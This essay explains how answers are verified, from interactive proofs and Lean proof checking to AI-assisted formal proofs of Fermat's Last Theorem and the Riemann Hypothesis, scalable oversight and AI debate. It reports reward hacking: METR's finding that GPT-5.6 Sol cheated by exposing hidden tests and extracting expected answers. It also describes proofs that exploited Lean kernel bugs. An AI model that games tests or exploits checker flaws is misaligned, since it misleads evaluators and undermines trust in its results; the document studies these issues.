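1. The verifier writes 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces the formula with *x* + *y* − *xy*, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The prover's claim is now that this expression adds up to 4 over the four combinations.
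2. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* alone, as an expression in *x*. The true answer is *x* + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two values of *x*. These add up to 3, so the prover has to send something else, such as 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
3. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, such as 5. The prover's expression gives 11.
4. The verifier puts 5 into the original expression and gets 5 when *y* is 0 and 1 when *y* is 1. The total is 6, so the prover lied.

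The false expression equals the true one only when *x* is 0. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the verifier picks *x* at random from a thousand numbers, the false expression will go undetected at most one time in a thousand. A formula with a hundred variables needs about a hundred rounds of questions, while checking every combination of values would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a fast verifier whenever the answer is "yes", but will almost always fail to do so when the answer is "no". PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, as well as deciding who wins from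 a given Hex position on a board of any size. Because the two classes are equal, a verifier can confirm the answers to these problems with a prover's help, even if it is far too weak to solve them itself.

The verifier's questions must be unpredictable, and the prover must be able to answer them. The second condition is often harder to meet. In principle, a few thousand rounds of questions could replace the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. But in the basic method the prover has to add up an expression over every combination, and there are more than 10¹¹²⁷ combinations of the 3,745 numbers left after simplification. The solver could finish only because it was able to skip nearly all of them.

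A verifier can also check a proof without a conversation if the prover writes it in a special format. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from 1992, shows that any certificate for a problem in NP can be rewritten, without becoming enormously longer, so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and any supposed proof of a false statement fails at least half the time, so after thirty repetitions the chance of a mistake is at most about one in a billion. The theorem also covers ordinary mathematics, because the problem of whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines is in NP.

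This wouldn't work with a proof in the usual format. If one line out of a thousand is wrong, a reader who picks three lines at random will miss it 99.7% of the time. In the special format, any attempted proof of a false statement has errors throughout the text. The check is reliable only if the prover fixes the whole text before learning which bits the verifier will read. Somebody still has to find the original proof and translate it into this format.

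### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians who want certainty usually have a computer check every step, and they increasingly need this help. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, says that the website collecting Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to check the argument, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to check it themselves.

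Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer programs were correct, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

- **The statement** is everything before the sign `:=`. It says that for any two statements P and Q, anyone who has a proof *h* of "P and Q" can get a proof of "Q and P".
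- **The proof term** comes after the sign. In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. The term takes the second part of *h* and then the first, and makes a new pair.
- **The kernel** is the small part of Lean that applies the logical rules. It works out that `h.2` proves Q and `h.1` proves P, so the pair proves "Q and P", as the statement requires. With the two parts the other way round, the term would not fit the statement and Lean would reject it.
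- **The axioms** are the statements that Lean accepts without proof. There are three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and the second lets a proof pick a member of any collection that isn't empty. The third lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, much as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. This theorem needs none of them.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that look for the next steps and build the term, or they ask a language model to write the proof. A mistake by a tactic or model normally does no harm, because the kernel checks every finished term. Most proofs also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

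In Lean, someone who doesn't have a proof yet can write "sorry" in its place and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, whose statement still had "sorry" for a proof at the time. Mathematicians could nevertheless assume the hypothesis and formally prove what would follow. The placeholder is very useful while work is unfinished, but leaving it in finished work is dangerous because "sorry" can stand in for a proof of anything, including a falsehood.

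### Statements that mean something else

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalises Goldbach's conjecture and forgets that it applies only to even numbers above 2. The number 2 isn't the sum of two primes, so a program could "refute" the conjecture in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it would in a textbook.

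The safeguard is to read the statement and every definition it relies on. This is much less work than reading the proof, although the definitions in a long project can be spread over many files. It also helps to use Mathlib's definitions, which many people have already used, and to prove a few simple facts about any new definition to see whether it behaves as expected.

*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this reading. It contains 197 cases from 18 Lean projects, each with a mathematical claim in words, its formal version and the definitions needed to interpret it. In 110 cases the two versions didn't match. The researchers searched the projects' histories for repairs and other signs of trouble, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often mismatches occur.

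The most common fault, found in 48 cases, was that the formal version applied to the wrong range of objects or had the wrong assumptions. The next most common, found in 30, was a wrong formula or quantity. One theorem about sums of random steps was meant to assume that each step averages zero, given everything known beforehand. The formal version also required each step to be known beforehand. Only steps of size zero satisfy both conditions, so the theorem had a valid proof but covered only this trivial case.

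The most accurate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the cases correctly. Calling every case a mismatch would have scored 56%. The model missed 21 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly flagged 12 correct versions. With longer instructions that asked for a detailed comparison, it missed eight of the 109 mismatches for which it gave a usable answer, but wrongly flagged 39 of the 85 correct versions. The longer instructions may be the better choice when a person will review every flagged case, since a false alarm then only wastes some of the reviewer's time.

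Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers used for these scores, and a person reviewed those that were uncertain or contradicted what the project's history suggested. Mistakes that both models make could therefore count as correct. A right verdict can also come with a wrong reason. In one case GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported a mismatch but dismissed the actual fault because of a false claim about algebra. Its reasons agreed with the reference explanation in 92 of the 101 mismatches it caught with the longer instructions.

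### Hidden axioms and redefined terms

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest mistakes from attempts to trick the user, and advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possible tricks. For everyday work, users need only look for the two blue ticks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. But the ticks also appear if the proof relies on an added axiom or on an earlier theorem whose proof is missing and marked "sorry".

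*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows how badly this can go wrong. It presents a very short, invalid proof of the theorem that Lean accepted. The proof used an option that lets Lean run fast compiled code and accept the result as an axiom. The compiled version of one function for extracting part of a text had a fault. When asked for a piece at an extremely distant position, it returned the whole text instead of nothing. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction.

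The safeguard is a command, `#print axioms`, that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For the bogus proof, it listed the three standard axioms and a fourth from the compiled code. It also exposes unfinished proofs, because Lean treats "sorry" as an axiom. A proof file can also contain a program that adds a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by running the stored proofs through the kernel again.

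A list of axioms won't show that a file has changed the meaning of a word or symbol. Suppose a file redefined *a*ⁿ as 1 for all numbers. Fermat's equation *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ would become 1 + 1 = 1, which is false, so the "theorem" that it has no solutions would look the same on the page but be trivial to prove.

A tool called comparator guards against this. A person first writes the statement in a separate file that the proof's author can't change. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated part of the computer and sends it through the kernel. It also checks that the proved theorem matches the statement in the separate file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. But if the person wrote the wrong statement in that file, comparator will accept a proof of it.

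### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Two became known in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that people who used comparator were safe from it.

The second was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, which the kernel accepted. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel dropped certain unused parts of a definition without checking them, so a proof could hide an invalid expression there. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the trick worked even with comparator. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour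 later.

The main safeguard is to check the proof again with an independently written kernel. Chris Bailey's nanoda is one such kernel, and comparator can now run it too, according to Lean's package index. Nanoda didn't have the bug that Kumar's proof exploited, but a week-old version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

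The Collatz episode suggests that two kernels protect people well against accidents but less well against a system that looks for weaknesses, since it can search both kernels for them. The kernels must also be independent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented another complete checker, which can check all of Mathlib but takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. It is written in Lean, so people can formally prove that parts of it are correct. But it had the same bug as the official kernel, because Carneiro had copied that kernel's way of handling such definitions.

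A commenter on Computational Complexity's post thought a misstated theorem was more likely to cause an error than a bug, because the known bugs seem to matter only in proofs designed to exploit them. This seems right for proofs that people write, but it is less reassuring for proofs by AI systems, because training that rewards a system whenever Lean accepts its proof also rewards it for exploiting a bug.

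### From the Liquid Tensor Experiment to Fermat's Last Theorem

Until recently, formal proofs took so much labour that mathematicians wrote them only for exceptional theorems, as with Flyspeck. In July 2019 the German mathematician Peter Scholze worked out a proof in his head over five days, but he wasn't sure it was right. The theorem was important for his plan to rebuild part of the foundations of topology. In December 2020 he publicly asked for help checking the proof in Lean, in a project known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

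Johan Commelin divided the proof into small parts and posted them online for volunteers, while Scholze answered their questions. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* reports that about a dozen mathematicians contributed, and that in May 2021 Lean verified the part Scholze doubted most. The volunteers finished checking the whole theorem in July 2022.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took a year to repair. The corrected proof appeared in 1995 and was 129 pages long. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard started a project to formalise the theorem in Lean, which participants expected to take years.

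Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude completed a formal proof of the theorem in eleven days, which the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates to 7–17 August 2026. Dozens of copies of the model worked together and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib contains. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

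The first attempts failed because the copies of Claude lost track of one another's work. The copies succeeded after Anthropic switched to a platform that records which theorems depend on which and describes each one in ordinary language. A researcher sometimes told Claude what to work on next. The proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument that mathematicians had already published, so Claude did not discover how to prove the theorem.

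Outsiders can't easily confirm Anthropic's account of the eleven days or of how little help people gave. But the company published the full proof, so anyone with enough computing power can check it. The proof contains no "sorry" and uses only the three standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. That statement is short and uses only elementary ideas, so it is unlikely to mean something other than what was intended.

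The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Mathematicians had trusted Wiles's proof for three decades, whereas Scholze had real doubts about his own. The larger benefit will probably come from formalising new proofs that nobody has had time to check. That may not require a large company's budget, since Anthropic's researchers also formalised a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days with three consumer subscriptions.

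### Problems with no formal statement

Lean, a proof checker, can check an answer only if someone can write the question in its language. Sometimes nobody has written the necessary definitions. In January 2026, Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, reportedly still had no definition of the Bessel functions, which physicists use constantly. Other concepts are hard to define. People who formalise physics sometimes write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for missing work, where the definition of a quantum field theory should be, and prove what they can without it.

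Many questions about the world can't be settled by proof alone. The proof checker Lean can verify that a bridge design satisfies a set of equations with a safe margin, but engineers have to test steel to find out whether the equations describe how it behaves. Likewise, only measurements can show whether AlphaFold has predicted a protein's real shape or whether a new drug is safe.

Other questions, such as whether a summary is fair or a policy is wise, depend on words with no agreed exact meaning. Mathematics has such questions too. Tao argues that solving a problem properly also means explaining the proof clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and eventually giving it a place in the standard theory. He expects AI to get better at explaining proofs, but warns that a text can be so smooth that readers don't notice which steps were hard. Lean can't check whether an explanation is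 good, so people have to judge it themselves or use less exact methods, such as listening to two AI systems debate it.

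## The 2026 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note and no paper. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and many thought it the most important open problem in their subject, so it is a harder test of what machines can do than any of the Erdős problems.

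The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but did not declare the problem solved. The institute expects the path from the announcement to a rigorous human understanding to be arduous.

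### Counting primes

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but at a predictable rate. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that around a large number *n*, roughly one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Around a million, this is about one in fourteen. Adding up 1/ln *n* for every *n* up to some limit therefore estimates how many primes there are below it. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives 78,498 primes among the first million numbers and an estimate of about 78,627, which is off by 129. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) the estimate is off by only 38,262, or about one in a million.

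The Riemann Hypothesis limits the error for larger numbers too. In 1976 the American mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error for any *x* above 2,657 is less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π). This limit is about 550 when *x* is a million and 1.1 million when *x* is a trillion, and the actual errors are much smaller. Nobody can count the primes below a thousand-digit number, but the hypothesis guarantees that roughly the first half of the estimate's digits are right.

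Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

When *s* is 2, the terms add up to about 1.645. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) explains how Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^(−*s*)), for each prime *p*. The two are equal because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

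Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* is the real part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, and so lie on one vertical line. Each of them adds a wave to the error in the prime count that grows roughly like *x*^*a*. Any zeros off the line would come in pairs. One zero in each pair would have a real part above 1/2, and its wave would eventually push the error past Schoenfeld's limit.

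Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros and found them all on the critical line. Such a search could have refuted the hypothesis by finding one zero off the line, but could never have proved it.

### Six weeks of work with Claude

Mathematicians had good reason to be suspicious of the announcement. People claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Even great mathematicians have been mistaken. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, presented what he called a simple proof (The Irish Times, *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?*), but other mathematicians did not accept it.

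Claude had also failed to prove the hypothesis when Anthropic asked it to try a few months earlier, but it improved a related result. According to Freedom Bunker, it increased the share of zeros known to be on the line.

On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* calls this a stepping stone towards the full hypothesis. It quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see even the weaker result proved in his lifetime. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement. The breakthrough came on 15 November, and Alpöge and Claude reached the more general result a day later.

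Alpöge says he set the direction and Claude did much of the technical mathematics. He had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and looked for a similar setting where they might apply to the primes. He wrote that from then on Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, who compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

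Outsiders can't confirm this account, because Alpöge released the code and the note but no record of his exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also benefits when its model gets the credit, and its shares had begun trading the day before. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied a commercial motive. Claude's earlier failure is only weak evidence that his guidance mattered, because by October Claude could also build on OpenAI's result and may have been a better model.

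### From repeated zeros to theta lifts

The proof adapts a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed in 1969 for the related problem of counting solutions to equations when only remainders matter. An example is counting the pairs of whole numbers *x* and *y* from 0 to 100 for which *y*² and *x*³ + *x* + 1 leave the same remainder when divided by 101. One would expect about 101 pairs. The counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis for such equations limits the error by a square root, as the hypothesis itself does for primes. The true number differs from 101 by at most 2√101, so it lies between 81 and 121.

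Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions as follows:

1. It constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and repeatedly so, in the way that (*x* − 3)² is zero twice over at *x* = 3. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity.
2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. If each solution counts at least *m* times, there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions. A polynomial of degree 1,000 that is zero ten times over at each solution leaves room for only 100 of them.

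This method is difficult to use for primes because whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Repeated zeros can be detected by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repeat. A theta function is an infinite sum with surprising symmetries, such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, in which the exponents are square numbers. A theta lift uses such functions to turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Alpöge credits Claude with the step he thinks will surprise mathematicians most, making the chain about √*X* lifts long when the sum runs over primes up to *X*. For primes up to a million, this would mean about a thousand lifts.

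Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has outlined the argument in fifteen steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the argument links the primes to a special class of elliptic curves, which are equations similar to the one above. A central idea is to construct objects that are divisible many times over, while a separate argument shows that they can't be very large. These two properties conflict. With ordinary whole numbers, for example, a number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ must be zero if its size is less than 2¹⁰⁰. In the proof, the conflict leads to bounds with the exponent 1/2 that the hypothesis requires.

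### Checking 17 million lines

Mathematicians tested the code first because nobody could begin by reading the argument. Andrew Sutherland, who had commented on the cycle double cover proof in July, ran many of the tests and published a log of the results.

The code first had to compile in Lean without errors. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files, which contain 17,374,215 lines. Dozens of other people also compiled the code. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on an isolated machine produced an identical exported proof of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

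The testers then looked for hidden assumptions. The archive's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A text search found no "sorry" and no added axioms, so the proof does not assume the hypothesis or leave a step unproved.

The next danger was that Alpöge and Claude had proved something other than the Riemann Hypothesis. They had used the formal statement already in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll had described sixteen months earlier in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so the statement excludes 1. Members of the Lean community copied the statement into a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator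 and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

A further test avoided the zeta function. In the 1980s the French mathematician Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln ln *n*. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, just below the limit of about 39,877. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof of this equivalence to obtain Robin's inequality, and comparator accepted the combined proof in full. Anyone who worries that Mathlib defines the zeta function wrongly can therefore look at a statement about sums of divisors instead.

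The proof also had to pass the kernels, the small programs that apply the logical rules. Maier reports that Lean's own checker accepted every file and that four independently written kernels accepted the proof. Nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. Another kernel, lean4lean, at first reached a step limit in five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised it.

The Collatz episode in July had shown that a false proof can get past two kernels with unrelated bugs. Con-leche and a similar kernel called con-ron offer better protection, because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. This guarantee assumes that the axioms of set theory are sound and that the computer runs the program correctly.

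On 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement declaring "full confidence" that the proof was correct (reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？*, 2026). They required a correct formal statement, code that compiles, a proof of that exact statement, and acceptance by the checkers. A Lean blog had published these four criteria on 12 November, three days before Alpöge's breakthrough, so nobody had chosen them to suit this proof.

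Some tests were still running on the morning of 22 November. The official kernel had accepted each file separately but had not finished checking the complete exported proof in either its normal or its stricter "paranoid" mode. Comparator had not finished the kernel stage of its run on the main proof, and Kevin Buzzard, who leads the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, was waiting for that run before giving his verdict. The results of these long runs do not seem to have been widely reported. They mattered less within days, when a much shorter proof of the same theorems passed its own checks. By 1 December, according to Root.cz, nobody had documented a serious error in the original proof.

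### Which functions the proof covers

Four of Alpöge's five theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are variants of the zeta function. Together, the theorems cover every Dirichlet L-function. One such function is 1 − 1/3^*s* + 1/5^*s* − 1/7^*s* + …, and its zeros control how evenly the primes divide between those that are one more than a multiple of 4, such as 13, and those that are three more, such as 11. Many headlines said he had proved the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians often use that name for a claim about many more families of functions, and most of that claim is still open.

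On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Its Lean proof adds three axioms, which stand for published theorems that nobody has yet formalised. An outside check confirmed that the code compiles and uses only those three extra axioms. Someone still has to check that each axiom matches the theorem it stands for, so the extension is much less secure than Alpöge's result.

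### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The original code was far longer than the argument required. On 23 November Alpöge said that it contained a lot of obvious junk but compiled anyway. Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions that prove the same five theorems. They designed one for readability and the other to be as compact as possible. Leaving out comments and blank lines in the shorter versions, the lengths compare as follows for someone who reads one line a minute for eight hours every day:

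| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 99 years |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 1 year 9 months |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 5 months |

HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives larger figures of 477,000 and 113,000 lines, which include comments and blank lines. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and none of his programs found an error. Sutherland's separate checks also went well.

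Press reports made the proof seem even longer. Alpöge had written in his note that his attempt at a prose version had passed 250,000 pages. Many outlets repeated this figure, and Maier quotes a mathematician who was more surprised by it than by the proof. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that Alpöge later said the figure was a joke and apologised. It is therefore not evidence that the proof is too long for people.

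Several groups have tried to write the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein produced a 265-page draft with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, but it lacked proofs of several intermediate results. Other accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to write an account in a few days. *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* (srednja.hr) describes it as the first readable account of the whole proof.

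AI systems wrote much of the longer accounts, and Root.cz reports that no one had fully reviewed them by the beginning of December. Lean checks only the code, so a prose explanation could contain a false step or leave out the key step even though the theorem is true.

### Whether people could have proved it without AI

The main reason to think people could not have proved the hypothesis is that so many excellent mathematicians had failed. Experts also did not expect a proof soon. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one around 2035. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Terence Tao suggested in October that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

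The best evidence on the other side is an unfinished manuscript. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a draft of about 940 pages that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. It takes a completely different approach. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, so its main ideas can't have come from Claude's proof.

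If Masullo's approach works, people could have proved the hypothesis without AI and were perhaps close to doing so. If it fails, it will remain unclear whether they could have, because anyone who works on the problem now knows that the hypothesis is true.

Even without Masullo's manuscript, the hypothesis was always within human reach in principle, because a person could check or copy each of the 76,000 lines by hand, along with the parts of Mathlib that those lines use. "Out of practical reach" describes a problem that people have a method for solving but that would take too long. Nobody had a method for proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so the phrase does not fit it well. It does fit the task of checking Alpöge's original code line by line, which would have taken one person a century.

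The case fits "not achieved so far" better than any earlier example, because more people had tried and failed to solve this problem, over a longer time, than any other that AI has helped to solve. But Alpöge had wanted to solve it since he was a student, and by his account he chose the approach. The proof came from a person working with an AI system, and it is unknown how Claude would have done without him.

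It is too early to say that people cannot understand the proof. Mathematicians often need months or years to absorb a difficult proof, even when its author can explain it, and this one had been out for two weeks when the Clay Institute published its update. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote soon after the release that no human understood it yet, and Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. But Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, expects that mathematicians can reduce it to a readable text of fewer than 10,000 pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000.

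The prize depends on this work as well as on the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and mathematicians must generally accept it. The two-year wait after publication rules out an award before the end of 2028. The institute wrote its rules before formal proofs became so powerful, but it said in December that it would keep their principles, which require correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

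## Checking answers that no formal proof can settle

Mathematicians could be confident in Alpöge's proof before any of them had understood it, because programs had verified every step. No such program exists for a new drug, a theory of inflation or a plan for the next twenty years. People can test these answers in practice, or they can judge the reasoning behind them, perhaps with help from other machines.

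### When testing the outcome is enough

Trying an answer out works well if the result comes soon, takes few resources to obtain and is easy to recognise, and if a failure does no lasting harm. A forecast of tomorrow's weather meets all these conditions. Anyone can compare a thousand forecasts with the weather that followed, without knowing how the program made them.

Some results come too late to be useful. Nobody alive today will find out whether a store for nuclear waste lasts 10,000 years. A government that raises the pension age will see what happens over the following decades, but not what would have happened without the change, so even the outcome may not settle whether the policy was right.

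Other tests cost too much. Suppose a new drug kills one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one such death. A trial with 30,000 patients has a 95% chance, but doctors might still blame a single death on something else.

A system can also do well on a test without having the ability that the testers care about. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A version of that model proved the cycle double cover conjecture a month later. METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person ten hours. It isn't a measure of how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026)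 explains.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means getting a better score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, the model's early submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

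| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | too long for the test to measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR's lowest estimate of how long a task the model can complete puts it roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The lowest comes from METR's usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures. This may underrate the model, which could perhaps have solved some of those tasks honestly. The highest counts those attempts as successes, so it gives the model credit for answers it stole. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several especially informative long tasks, so the interval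 for that estimate stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on other test results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. METR also can't count cheating that it fails to detect. It found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring because it was fairly easy to see, but warned that a future model that seems to behave better may only have learned to avoid detection.

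### How debate works

When people can't test an answer, they have to judge it, and it may be too long or too technical for them. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes debate as the most widely known way of approaching it. The proposal comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems play the following game:

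1. Both systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which system gave the most useful true information.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, and self-play trains both of them to win more often.

After training, people can ask a system for its answer and skip the debate. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false answer, but an opponent only has to expose one part.

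Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,000. The right answer is 168, but the first system gives 169. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 1,000.

1. The second system disputes the total, so the first has to split it. It claims 95 primes up to 500 and 74 from 501 to 1,000.
2. The second system accepts the 95 and disputes the 74. The first then claims 37 primes from 501 to 750 and 37 from 751 to 1,000.
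3. The second system disputes the last figure, which should be 36, and they go on halving the disputed range.
4. After at most ten splits, the dispute is about one number. The first system has to claim, for example, that 901 is prime. The judge finds that 901 = 17 × 53, and the second system wins.

Forty splits would be enough for the primes up to a trillion. The judge never sees most of the count, but the first system can't win with a wrong total if its opponent always disputes a half whose count is wrong.

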